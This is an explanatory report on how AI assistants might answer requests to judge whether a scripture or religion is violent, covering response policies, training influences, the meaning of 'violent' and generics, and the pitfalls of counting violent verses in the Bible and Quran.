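# How AI assistants should answer when asked to judge a scripture or religious tradition

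## Why does an assistant need a policy for questions about scripture?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions about religion. Most are probably requests for information or help, such as what a passage means, when a fast begins, or how to explain a parable to children. Others ask the assistant to judge, such as whether the Bible is violent, whether Islam is more violent than Christianity, or whether Buddhism is really a religion of peace. Developers have to decide how their assistants will handle these questions, and no response, including a refusal to answer, will seem fair to every believer and every critic.

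If a user asks only "Is the Quran violent?", an assistant might decline to judge and reply, "I leave that judgement to the book's readers. I can show you what it says about war and peace, and explain the history behind those passages."

An assistant might instead describe the dispute: "People who know the Quran well disagree. Some critics point to verse 9:5, which tells believers to kill polytheists, and argue that it justifies holy war in any age. Many Muslims answer that the verse concerned particular tribes that had broken a treaty, and that verse 2:190 forbids aggression. I'll leave you to weigh those readings."

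Or the assistant might report what specialists think: "Scholars agree that the Quran contains both commands to fight and commands to make peace. Most historians connect the fighting verses with the wars of Muhammad's community in seventh-century Arabia. Scholars disagree about whether the later, harsher verses override the earlier ones."

None of these replies gives a yes or no answer. They draw on mostly the same facts, but each could leave a user with a different idea of what kind of question they had asked.

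### Scripture, tradition and the three policies

In this report, scripture means a text that a community treats as sacred and authoritative. The definition depends on the community as much as on the text. The Hebrew Bible is scripture for Jews and, as the Old Testament, for Christians, but a historian of the ancient Near East treats it as a source like any other.

A tradition is a religion as people have practiced it and argued over it through time, including its interpretations and institutions. It can differ from the literal text of its scripture. Deuteronomy 21 orders a town to stone a stubborn and rebellious son. One opinion in the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic debate, is that no such son ever existed or ever will, and that the passage is there for people to study. So a question about the Torah and a question about Judaism may need different answers even when both concern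 the same verse.

The answer to an evaluative question praises, condemns or ranks something as well as describing it. "Does Krishna urge Arjuna to fight?" is a descriptive question about the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture set on a battlefield, and the answer is yes. "Is the Gita a violent book?" is evaluative, because calling a book violent usually means finding fault with it, although "violent" has several meanings. Praise is also a judgment, so an assistant that refuses to call Islam violent but calls Buddhism peaceful is still judging religions.

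The three invented replies each follow a different policy. Under an avoidance policy, the assistant declines to give or imply a judgement. Not implying one is the harder part, because an assistant could refuse a verdict in its first sentence and then list only the bloodiest verses. Under a balanced-perspectives policy, the assistant sets out the main positions and leaves the judgement to the user, but somebody still has to decide which positions are the main ones. The balanced reply above included a sentence on critics and a sentence on Muslims who limit verse 9:5 to its original setting, but left out militants who read it as a standing order. Under a scholarly-consensus policy, the assistant reports what relevant scholars agree on and where they disagree. This policy includes a view only if it has persuaded specialists, whereas a balanced answer includes views because people hold them.

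An assistant could also just say yes or no. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seems to rule out something close to this. Its researchers wrote in October 2026 that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth", according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). But whether the Quran tells anyone to kill is a question about what the text contains, and an assistant can answer it without judging whether God revealed the Quran. OpenAI's statement therefore gives less guidance on questions about violence than it seems to.

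### Where an assistant's stance comes from

An assistant whose developers never thought about religion will still handle it in some characteristic way, such as by leaving it out. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes how a group of American universities tested 14 models and found that nearly all of them left religion out when answering ethical questions, while most of the 1,125 Americans in an accompanying survey expected religious perspectives to appear. It is unlikely that nearly every developer wrote a rule telling its models to leave religion out.

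Part of the habit comes from the training data. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. If "Quran" often appears near "terrorism" in that text, the model becomes more likely to move from one subject to the other, even though nobody specified an opinion of Islam at this stage. English-language text also includes far more about the Gospel of Matthew than about the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, so a model has more material for a careful answer about Matthew.

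Developers then train the model on preferred answers. People, or other models working from written guidelines, compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer fits a score to their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a reply that declines to judge the Quran over one that lays out the dispute. The declining reply then scores about 0.85 higher. Further training makes high-scoring replies more common. In the textbook version it multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. Set $\beta$ to 0.1, a value researchers often use, and a model that once gave the two replies equally often will now decline nearly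 5,000 times for every time it lays out the dispute.

In practice, training usually stops well short of that limit, and scores are noisy. But the direction still matters, because three in ten raters wanted the other answer and almost no user will see it.

Written rules are a third influence. Developers publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and use them to guide raters or to train the model directly. CEFE-AI (2026), the university consortium behind the 14-model test, introduces its first results with a line from OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, which says the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". That line leans towards leaving judgements to the user, but it doesn't specify how a model should answer a question about verse 9:5.

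Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a different standard. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes him as saying in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". This standard seems hard to apply to a scripture. If half of humanity thought the Quran violent and half thought it peaceful, the average would be a middle position that few people held, and weighting by headcount would let the views of large religions outweigh those of small ones. An anthropologist in the same article warns that drawing on religion to teach AI morality can favour certain traditions and distort others.

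Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, consulted religious thinkers, including the head of AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he recalls the staff saying that the questions "have become too big for us".

The last influence takes effect while the product is running. An operator, meaning a business or organisation that builds a product on a model, gives the model standing instructions, which the software places before whatever the user types. A bank can tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss religion. A publisher of school materials can ask the same model for several viewpoints with references, and a Quran-study app can ask for answers from within one school of Islamic law. None of them has to retrain the model, so it could follow different policies when answering the same question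 in different products.

It is hard to tell from the outside how much each of these influences contributes. The *AI Christian Benchmark* from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, tested seven assistants from 2025 on questions about Christianity and found wide differences. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity mostly guided readers towards Christian faith. Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Meta's Llama mostly guided them away from it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave roughly equal space to different faiths. The organisation reasons that the companies use similar technology and training data, and surmises that the differences must come from decisions by their alignment teams, who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training.

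That is plausible, and it fits the arithmetic above, but the comparison cannot establish it. Perplexity is a search product that runs on several models, so its answers also depend on which web pages it retrieves. The DeepSeek model tested was a small version built on Alibaba's Qwen. And an organisation that wants assistants to commend Christianity has its own idea of what counts as guiding a reader "away". A cleaner test would train several copies of one base model on different preferences and ask them all the same questions.

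### One question, many askers

A teacher who is asked "Is the Quran violent?" can see who is asking, but an assistant often has only the question. It may come from a student with an essay due, a Muslim who has just seen verse 9:5 in a hostile video and is shaken by it, a critic who has read the whole book and wants an argument, or someone looking for a quotation to send to a local mosque.

Believers, students, critics, and people with a grudge may all ask an assistant to judge a scripture. If the assistant declines, it spares the believer an outsider's verdict but gives the student little to write about, and the critic and the person with a grudge may conclude that the company is hiding something. If it lays out the dispute, the student has material for an essay, but the person with a grudge gets the verse he wanted and can delete the rebuttal. Developers therefore can't pick the best reply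 by picturing one of these people. They need a policy, meaning a rule for questions of this type, written or not, and have to judge it by its effects on everyone likely to ask such questions.

Consistency is another reason to have a policy. A reply about the Quran can be accurate and courteous but still unfair if the same assistant is more lenient about the Book of Joshua, in which the Israelites kill the people of Jericho. Readers can see this unfairness only by comparing the replies. A ChatGPT user described a similar problem in *Urgent Concern*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The user complained that GPT-4o, an older model, gave different answers about religion in different languages, and that people were sharing the discrepancy as if an objective intelligence had endorsed their faith. The user wanted the assistant to be neutral in every language or to take no position at all. This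 is one person's report and doesn't show how common the problem was.

Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. The main reason in their statistical models was that religious people look for moral guidance from many sources; a smaller one was that they granted AI more authority as a moral adviser. These are correlations, and they concern moral advice in general rather than opinions about scripture. But someone who already gives an assistant some moral authority may be more affected by its verdict on their holy book than a sceptic would be.

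Some believers use AI assistants in religious work. OpenAI's *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT* (2026), a promotional profile, describes a pastor in Washington, D.C., who uses ChatGPT to think about how a young congregation will respond to a Bible passage. A biased answer to him could influence what his whole congregation hears.

### How often people ask

ChatGPT received about 70 million religion-related requests a week from September 2025 to September 2026, according to an OpenAI analysis reported by The Christian Post. About 45% concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism.

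Around 22 million requests a week focused on studying religious texts. Another 16 million dealt with practices and holidays, and a similar number with beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity, or more than 11 million a week, were about Bible passages. If OpenAI counted text study the same way in both figures, the Bible accounts for about half of those 22 million requests, even though Islam draws more requests overall.

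These questions are a small share of ChatGPT use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Seventy million a week would be about 0.4% of the weekly total. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to 900 million in early 2026, the figure that Zheng et al. cite.

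OpenAI describes the people making these requests largely as believers deepening their own faith. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter, which gives that description some support. But people seldom state their religion in their messages, and Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some users could be learning about other people's faiths. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the more favorable description.

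These figures don't show how many requests ask for a judgement. "What does verse 9:5 mean?" and "Does verse 9:5 prove that Islam is violent?" could both fall under the study of religious texts. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* covers usage more broadly, but it would not separate them either. It distinguishes "doing", where the user wants a piece of work produced, from "asking", where the user wants information or clarification, and both questions look like asking. If between one in a thousand and one in a hundred religious requests called for a verdict, ChatGPT alone would receive 70,000 to 700,000 of them a week, but the true share could lie outside that range.

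The shares for the five named religions add up to 86%, which leaves nearly 10 million requests a week that neither press report explains. Some may concern religion in general, or several religions at once. Others presumably concern smaller faiths, and in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, published in the modern Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognises and counts those. Pagan practices are easy for a sorting system to miss. A question about a solstice rite could be classed as religion, folklore or event planning, depending on how the categories were defined. A developer that used such counts to choose which religions to test its policy on would test Islam and Christianity thoroughly and might never test Paganism.

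## What does "Is this scripture violent?" ask?

A developer can test an assistant on every religion, large and small, and still not know which answers are good ones, because users who ask whether a scripture is violent want to know different things. They may be asking any of these questions:

1. Does the text describe violence?
2. Does it command violence or approve of it?
3. Do its commands apply to readers today?
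4. Do readers act on it?
5. Is it worse than other texts?
6. Is violence essential to the tradition that uses it?

Someone can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the last. The questions also need different evidence, and some still require a value judgement after all the evidence is in.

### The Book of Joshua, read six ways

The Book of Joshua, part of the Hebrew Bible, tells how the Israelites conquered Canaan. The statement "The Book of Joshua is violent" is plainly true if it means that the book describes violence. In chapter 6 the Israelites kill everyone in Jericho, young and old, except the family of a woman who had hidden their spies, and in chapter 8 they kill twelve thousand people at Ai. Anyone can check this by reading the book, without deciding whether the killing was right or even whether it happened (most archaeologists doubt that the conquest took place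 as told).

It is harder to tell whether the book approves of the killing, because a narrator can describe an atrocity in order to condemn it. Near the end of the Book of Judges, a mob rapes a woman to death, and the narrator treats the episode as a sign that order had collapsed. In Joshua, by contrast, God orders the destruction, and in chapter 11 the narrator commends Joshua for leaving nothing undone that God had commanded. This takes some interpretation, but readers can agree that the narrator approves of the conquest whether they themselves find it just or appalling.

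"Do the commands apply today?" can be a question about what religious authorities have ruled or about what God wants. An outsider can find out what the rulings are, for instance that the commands concerned particular nations that no longer exist. Surveying the rulings won't settle the theological question of whether God wants anyone to carry out such commands now. An assistant can report the rulings without taking a position on that question.

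Finding out whether readers act on Joshua requires studying the readers. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, saw the country's army as a modern version of Joshua's, according to TheTorah.com's *Joshua's Conquest* (2021). JNS's *Joshua hero or villain*, a hostile review of a book by the scholar Rachel Havrelock, repeats her quotation from General Moshe Dayan: "We are … following the Joshua conquest". Such remarks show that leaders used Joshua to describe their wars, but not that anyone fought because of it.

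The researcher George Tamarin came closer to measuring an effect. He gave Israeli schoolchildren an account of Joshua's campaign and an almost identical story about a "General Lin". The Independent reports that about 60% said Joshua was quite right, while 75% thought General Lin was wrong. Tamarin concluded that chauvinism affects moral judgement and that uncritical Bible teaching forms prejudices. But the children may have been siding with their own ancestors, deferring to scripture, or both, and the comparison can't separate these motives. A third story about an Israelite general who isn't in the Bible would have helped. Approving of a massacre in a story is also very different from committing one.

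To answer "Is it worse than other texts?", an assistant needs a second text and a standard of comparison, and users often supply neither. On the Mesha Stele, an inscription from the ninth century BCE, a king of Moab boasts of killing seven thousand people in an Israelite town and dedicating them to his god. Joshua looks fairly typical of its region when compared with that inscription, but terrible when compared with the Book of Ruth. Counting violent passages might help, but somebody would still have to make a value judgement about whether one massacre that God commands is worse than ten that the narrator merely records.

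The last question is whether violence is essential to the tradition. One test is whether the tradition would still be the same religion without the violence. In *Is it Essentialism to Claim that Some Religions Foster Violence – and Some Do Not?*, the theologian Dirk Ansorge discusses the Aztecs, who sacrificed people because they believed the Sun would otherwise stop moving. This belief was central to their understanding of how the world works. Ansorge uses the case to argue against the popular view that all religions are equally ambivalent about violence. He argues that if any religion could justify war as easily as peace, religious ideas would make no difference to what people do, which few believers could accept.

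Joshua is a less clear case. The Israeli writer and politician S. Yizhar wanted to discard the book because of its slaughter, so he could evidently imagine Jewish culture without it. Someone could answer that God's promise of the land runs through the whole Torah, and that the conquest fulfils it. History can show what Judaism and Christianity have survived changing or abandoning. But how much a religion can change before it becomes a different one is partly a judgement, and believers disagree about it.

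### Is "violent" a criticism?

Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985. "Bad" is thin because it conveys little beyond disapproval, whereas calling an act cruel also gives some idea of what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". The facts help determine whether an act is cruel, and its cruelty is often a reason not to do it.

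If "violent" is a thick term, an assistant that says "Yes, Joshua is violent" has condemned the book, even if the assistant only meant to report what happens at Jericho.

On the most widely accepted view, the evaluation is part of what a thick word means. That would explain why "It was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a contradiction. Pekka Väyrynen argues instead that the evaluation is usually a background assumption that speakers take for granted and that isn't the point of what they are saying. Part of his evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", and will also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" The praise is still present in the question, although the question doesn't assert that Isolde is anything, which suggests that the praise isn't only part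 of what a speaker asserts by calling her chaste.

"Violent" implies criticism less consistently than "cruel" does. A fan of war films might well say, "It's a violent film, and not bad in any way for it." Somebody who calls a history of the Eastern Front a violent book probably means that its subject is violent, and nobody thinks worse of the historian. But "a violent law code" suggests one that orders officials to flog or stone people, and adding "and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a provocation. A person who approved of the code would probably call it strict.

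So "violent" seems to be thick in some uses and not in others. Väyrynen's account explains this more easily than the standard view does, because background assumptions can change with the subject. A defender of the standard view could reply that the word has several meanings. All of these arguments rely on judgments about what sounds odd in English, and English speakers don't always agree on those.

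Scriptures make the problem worse because they contain stories, chronicles and laws, sometimes in the same book. A historian who calls Joshua violent may mean that it depicts violence, as a film can, but a believer may hear that it prescribes violence, as a law code can.

Defining "violence" doesn't remove the difficulty. Some philosophers define it as the illegitimate use of force. On that definition, a reader who thinks God authorised the conquest would have to say the fall of Jericho involved no violence, which is a strange description of it. Coady (1998), in *Violence*, objects that such definitions decide in advance whether violence is ever permissible. He also criticises very wide definitions, such as those that include "structural violence", meaning harm from unjust social arrangements. A scripture that accepts slavery or a fixed caste order would be violent in that sense even if it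 described no fighting. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Concept of Violence* quotes the philosopher Vorobej calling the concept "highly ambiguous and . . . extremely vague". An assistant can often avoid this dispute by using plainer words, such as "God orders the Israelites to kill the inhabitants".

Some Muslims object to being asked whether Islam is violent, whatever the answer, because the question implies suspicion. People who avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste do so for a different reason: they reject the value behind "chaste", whereas most Muslims presumably agree that violence is usually bad. A point made by Brent Kyle, who defends the standard view of thick words, fits the Muslims' objection better. He notes that asking whether Isolde is chaste implies that the speaker thinks she might be. Similarly, people rarely ask whether Quakerism is violent, and anyone who did would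 seem to have a reason to suspect that it is.

### From a verse to a religion to its followers

"Muslims are violent" and "tigers are striped" are generics, meaning general statements without a quantity word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black, as "most" would.

People sometimes accept generics that fit few cases and reject generics that fit most. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie observed that "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" sounds true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, while "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, although about 70% of books are. Her explanation is that people generalise from very few cases, sometimes from one, when the property is dangerous. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* describes an earlier experiment in which adults accepted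 "striking" generics, such as "Sharks attack people", 77% of the time and generics such as "Tigers have stripes" 96% of the time. That gap is quite small given how few sharks ever attack anyone.

Danger alone doesn't lead people to generalise about a group. An office chair once exploded and killed someone, but nobody concludes that office chairs explode. *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (Saul, 2017) summarises Leslie's view that people must also think the group's members share a hidden nature, so that even the harmless ones would do harm "given half a chance". Many people think this of mosquitoes, and some think it of Muslims. Leslie holds that "Muslims are terrorists" is false, because being Muslim is a poor predictor of being a terrorist, but that a single attack can be enough to make people believe it.

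Comparing groups can also make a generalization sound true when it doesn't fit most members. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reports that people accept "Democrats support affirmative action" even if only 25% of Democrats do, as long as the figure for Republicans is 5%. To use invented figures, suppose that one in 100,000 followers of religion A commits a violent attack in a given year, compared with one in 500,000 followers of religion B. Religion A's rate is five times as high, so "followers of A are violent" may sound true, although 99,999 out of 100,000 attacked nobody. If an assistant answers "Are Muslims violent?" with a bare yes, the user can't tell whether it means a difference in rates like this one or that half of Muslims are violent.

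Generics may also change what people think a group is. In the experiments that Rhodes and colleagues review, children looked at a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Some heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The children who heard generics were more likely to think that Zarpies are born with such traits and can't be otherwise. Psychologists call this way of thinking essentialising. Similar experiments found the effect in adults, and it lasted for at least several days.

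Answering with a bare no has problems too. In another experiment, children heard one speaker say that Zarpies have striped hair and a second reply, "No they don't!" Other children heard the second speaker object that only this Zarpie had striped hair. The first group essentialised Zarpies more, even though the speakers had disagreed about what Zarpies are like. "No, Muslims are peaceful" might likewise reject the accusation but keep the idea that Muslims are all one sort of person. The Secular Frontier's *The "heart" of a religion* complains that critics object to essentialism when someone places violence at the heart of Islam, but seldom when someone says that violence has no place there.

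These experiments provide only limited evidence here. Most of the research is on children, and adults pay more attention to the content of a generic statement. The experiments are also about groups of people, whereas "Islam" names a tradition, so applying the results to "Islam is violent" is an extrapolation. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* found that generics led children to treat a group as a real kind, but argues that this needn't involve believing in an essence. Rhodes and colleagues count belief in a natural kind as one strand of essentialism, so the disagreement is partly about what "essentialism" means.

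Saul has a more practical objection. Many of the studies compared "Zarpies" only with "this Zarpie", so "many Zarpies" might have been just as harmful. She also recalls a shopkeeper who told her that many Asian men are abusive to women. That is true of men from any ethnic group, but the shopkeeper had implied that being Asian was relevant. "Some Muslims are violent" likewise implies that being Muslim is relevant. Saul recommends asking instead for evidence of how many of the world's more than a billion Muslims are terrorists, and whether being Muslim makes a person more likely to become one. This seems right whichever side is correct about essences.

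Those questions are about people, but the conversation may have begun with a verse. Someone might quote a Quranic command to fight, conclude that Islam is violent, and then conclude that Muslims are violent. The first conclusion needs evidence that the tradition treats the verse as a continuing command, and the second needs evidence that Muslims follow it. The Conversation's *The truth about whether Islam is a religion of violence or peace* rejects the first conclusion for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, because all three have scriptures that refer to both violence and peace.

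The same careless inference can also work in a religion's favor. Many people associate Buddhism with peace and so expect Buddhists to be peaceful. Malik (2014), in *Is there something about Islam*, describes monks in Myanmar and Sri Lanka who led pogroms against Muslims and used religious texts to justify them. Judging all of Buddhism by those monks would be just as careless.

Some generics express how members of a group ought to be rather than how they are. *What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) calls these normative generics and distinguishes them from descriptive ones. "Boys don't cry" is usually normative, so a crying boy doesn't refute it. A Muslim who says "Islam is peace" may also be stating an ideal, and an assistant that replied with casualty figures would be misreading it as a description.

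### Is taking the question apart a way of avoiding it?

A parent who asks whether a film is violent wants a yes or no and would be annoyed to get six questions back. Users who ask whether the Quran is violent may feel the same and suspect that the assistant is hiding an embarrassing answer.

Ahmed Afzaal, a scholar of comparative religion, argues in Truthout's *"Is Islam a Religion of Peace?" Is Not the Right Question* that the best response to that question is no response. He rightly objects that it allows only two answers, that it treats a religion as a single unchanging thing, and that "peace" is so obviously a good word that the question is really about whether Islam is good. But he also says, without giving evidence, that the overwhelming majority of people who ask it have already made up their minds. An assistant that believed him would refuse to answer a student who simply didn't know.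 Afzaal denies that he is evading the problem and suggests better questions, such as what resources a religion has for making peace, but answering those wouldn't tell a user whether the Quran contains commands to kill.

The distinctions are useful only where they change the answer, and most replies need two or three at most. An assistant asked whether the Book of Joshua is violent could say: "Yes. The Israelites kill the populations of whole towns, and the narrator presents this as God's command. Most Jewish and Christian authorities don't treat it as an instruction for today, though people have used it to justify conquest." This reply answers the question directly in about forty words, and the user could check each claim.

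If a reply to "Is the Quran violent?" contains no claim that could be wrong, the user has good reason to call it evasive.

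## Can the violence in different scriptures be counted and compared?

An assistant that answers "Is the Bible more violent than the Quran?" with a number is hard to accuse of evasion, but its answer depends on which count it uses. A software company's count, which many news outlets reported in 2016, found killing and destruction in 5.3% of the Old Testament and 2.1% of the Quran. Another list, already in circulation by then, gives the Quran about twice the Bible's share of cruel or violent passages. The two can disagree without either containing a mistake, because their makers counted different things.

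### How a count works

Anyone counting the violence in a scripture first has to choose an edition and a translation. Catholic Bibles include 1 and 2 Maccabees, two books largely about a war, which Protestant Bibles leave out. The King James Version has "Thou shalt not kill" where the New International Version has "You shall not murder", so a search for "kill" finds that commandment only in the King James.

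The next choice is what unit to count. Counting verses would give David's killing of Goliath, which takes three verses of 1 Samuel, more weight than the killing of everyone in Jericho, which takes one verse of the Book of Joshua.

Anyone counting violent passages also has to define violence. *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts* (Abdelhalim and Regneri, 2025) quotes a historian's definition of violence as a physical act in which one human being harms another. That leaves out Noah's flood, the drowning of Pharaoh's army and hell, because God is responsible for them. *A Statistical Study of the Concepts of Mercy and Violence* (Bani Talebi, Darzi and Moradi, 2025) starts from the World Health Organization's much wider definition, which includes psychological harm and deprivation. It counts threats of hell and even the Quran's "Woe to those who give less in measure",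 a warning to dishonest traders.

With a definition in hand, somebody has to code each passage, meaning decide whether it fits. Ideally two people do this separately, but the obvious way of reporting their agreement can flatter them. Suppose each coder marks 3% of verses as violent and they agree about 95% of all verses. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 3% at random would agree about 94% of the time, simply because most verses are about something else. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, takes out the agreement expected by chance:

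$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for these two coders is about 0.14. Of the verses that one of them calls violent, the other agrees on only one in six.

Agreement between coders rises when someone rules on the disputed cases. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pushy users, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 on a similar scale after such rulings. The study notes that the higher figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. In a count of violence in scripture, one person's rulings might likewise decide whether passages about hell are included.

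The last step is to divide by length, or not to. Two invented texts show how much these choices matter:

| Measure | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in verses | 1,000 | 200 |
| Violent passages (one verse each) | 60 | 20 |
| Share of the text | 6% | 10% |
| Passages that depict violence | 54 | 10 |
| Passages that command violence | 6 | 10 |
| Commands to kill a whole population | 4 | 0 |

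Text A has three times as many violent passages as text B, but they make up a larger share of text B. Text A also has more depictions of violence, while text B has more commands to commit it, though all of the worst commands are in text A. An advocate for either text could accurately quote whichever row favors it.

### The OdinText figures

Tom Anderson ran a market-research software company in Connecticut. According to Toledo Blade's *The Bible, the Qur'an and violence computerized* (2016), he wanted to demonstrate his product, OdinText, on something other than customer surveys and call-centre logs. The company's press release, OdinText's *Is the Quran Really More Violent than the Bible?* (2016), reports that the software found references to killing and destruction in 5.3% of the Old Testament, 2.8% of the New Testament and 2.1% of the Quran, and that it analysed all three texts in under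 two minutes. Anderson's *Text analysis answers* (2016) gives the same figures.

These must be percentages of verses or something close to verses, though neither the release nor Anderson's verdict specifies the unit. Anderson also puts the word "Lord" at 28% of the Old Testament, which is too high to be a share of its words. He gives totals of just over 23,000 verses for the Old Testament, just under 8,000 for the New Testament and just over 6,000 for the Quran, so the percentages come to roughly 1,220, 220 and 130 verses.

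Adjusting for length with Anderson's word totals puts the Quran above the New Testament. Anderson lists 623,000 words for the Old Testament, 185,000 for the New Testament and 78,000 for the Quran, which works out at about 20, 12 and 17 violent verses per 10,000 words. But the Quran total is probably wrong, because 78,000 looks like the length of the Arabic original and Anderson used an English translation. English versions are roughly twice as long, which would lower the Quran's rate to about 8 and put it last again. The Old Testament has the highest rate either way.

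The bigger problem is that a single keyword is a poor guide to what a sentence means. Raymond Ibrahim, a critic of Islam, makes this objection in *Is the Christian Bible More 'Bloodthirsty' than the Quran?*, published by the Middle East Forum, a think tank that campaigns against Islamism. He points out that such a count treats the killings of Jesus and the early Christian martyr Stephen as the same kind of violence as an order to kill idolaters. He is right about that, and the problem affects the Quran too. Verse 5:32 likens killing one person to killing all mankind, so a search for "kill" would count this condemnation of killing as violence. The same search would miss verse 8:12, which contains an order to strike at necks and fingertips but doesn't use the word "kill".

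Anderson's other figures also call for caution. Faith or belief comes up in 7.6% of the Quran but only 0.2% of the Old Testament. The low figure probably doesn't mean that faith matters little in the Old Testament, because its writers more often describe people as trusting, fearing or obeying God. Forgiveness or grace scores 6.3% in the Quran, partly because "the Merciful" so often follows God's name. Anderson thinks that repetition is meaningful, and perhaps it is, but it doesn't mean that 6.3% of the book discusses forgiveness.

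He called the analysis "superficial" and said it was not conclusive. But the news report *'Violence more common' in Bible than Quran, text analysis reveals* described the Old Testament as "more than twice as violent as the Quran", treating a count of mentions as a judgment of how violent each book is. Al Islam's *Understanding Islam*, a Muslim defence of the faith, cites the figures as further evidence that critics of Islam cherry-pick verses. The headline probably appears more often than his caveat in the web text used to train AI assistants.

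### Lists made by hand

A person counting violent passages can tell a murder from a law against murder. *How the Bible condones terrorism* (2016), a polemical article, cites "one count" of 532 cruel or violent passages in the Quran and 1,321 in the Bible. These figures probably come from the Skeptic's Annotated Bible, a website that labels verses in both books that its author considers cruel, unjust or absurd. The Bible has more of these passages, but if each is one verse, they make up a larger share of the Quran (about 8.5%, compared with 4.2% of the Bible).

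This list and OdinText give nearly the same figure for the Bible, with Anderson's results for the two testaments combining to about 4.6%. For the Quran, OdinText's figure is 2.1% and the list's is 8.5%. Much of that gap is probably due to the Quran's frequent warnings of hellfire. A sceptic looking for cruelty will mark those warnings, but a search for killing and destruction will miss most of them.

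The advantage of a published list is that readers can look up each entry and dispute it. But if the compiler set out to find fault with scripture and no second person coded the passages, the list is weak evidence of how much fault there is.

Bani Talebi and colleagues, who work at a university in Tehran, have the opposite sympathies. They tested critics' claim that Muhammad's message was peaceful in Mecca, where he was weak, and turned violent in Medina, where he held power. They scored every violent or merciful phrase in the Quran. Each phrase gets 1, 2 or 3 points for intensity, which they multiply by 3 for physical or sexual violence, 2 for psychological violence and 1 for deprivation. Verse 17:8 says that God may show mercy, that he will punish people again if they sin again, and that he has made hell a prison for disbelievers. The threat of punishment counts as moderate and the mention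 of hell as severe, so the verse scores (2 + 3) × 2 = 10 for violence. The mercy counts as moderate and scores 2 × 2 = 4.

Divided by word count, the violence totals were 0.20 for the Meccan chapters and 0.19 for the Medinan ones. These similar scores don't refute the critics, although the paper concludes that they do, because the kind of violence changed. By the paper's own account, the Meccan chapters dwell on hell and on peoples whom God destroyed, while the Medinan chapters contain the rules for war and criminal punishment. Under the paper's weights, three threats of hell count as much as two orders to kill of the same intensity. A critic who cares about orders to kill would want those counted separately. Two of the paper's three authors were also among the six experts who approved its method.

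### Can language models do the coding?

Reading 31,000 Bible verses closely takes a long time, and language models can help. Abdelhalim and Regneri tested several on the works of Plutarch, the ancient Greek biographer, using a database in which historians had already marked the violent passages. On 500 test passages, the general-purpose model GPT-4o mini found 74% of the violent ones and wrongly flagged about 12% of the rest. After training on the task, a smaller model, BERT, found 99% and wrongly flagged 5%. The database doesn't record how often its human coders agreed, so it is hard to know how difficult the task is for people.

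GPT-4o mini is old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But even modest error rates can ruin a comparison when violence is rare. Suppose 5% of the verses in one scripture are violent and 2% in another. A model with GPT-4o mini's error rates would flag about 15% of the first and 13% of the second. Most of the flags would be false alarms, and the 2.5-to-1 difference between the scriptures would almost disappear.

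Agreement among several models wouldn't solve this. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used models to classify written instructions for programming tools and compared their classifications with those of human coders from an earlier study. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67 to 0.80 between models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people. Models that interpret text in similar ways can agree on an answer that people would reject. Scripture seems a likely place for this, since the models were trained on much the same web pages about the Quran.

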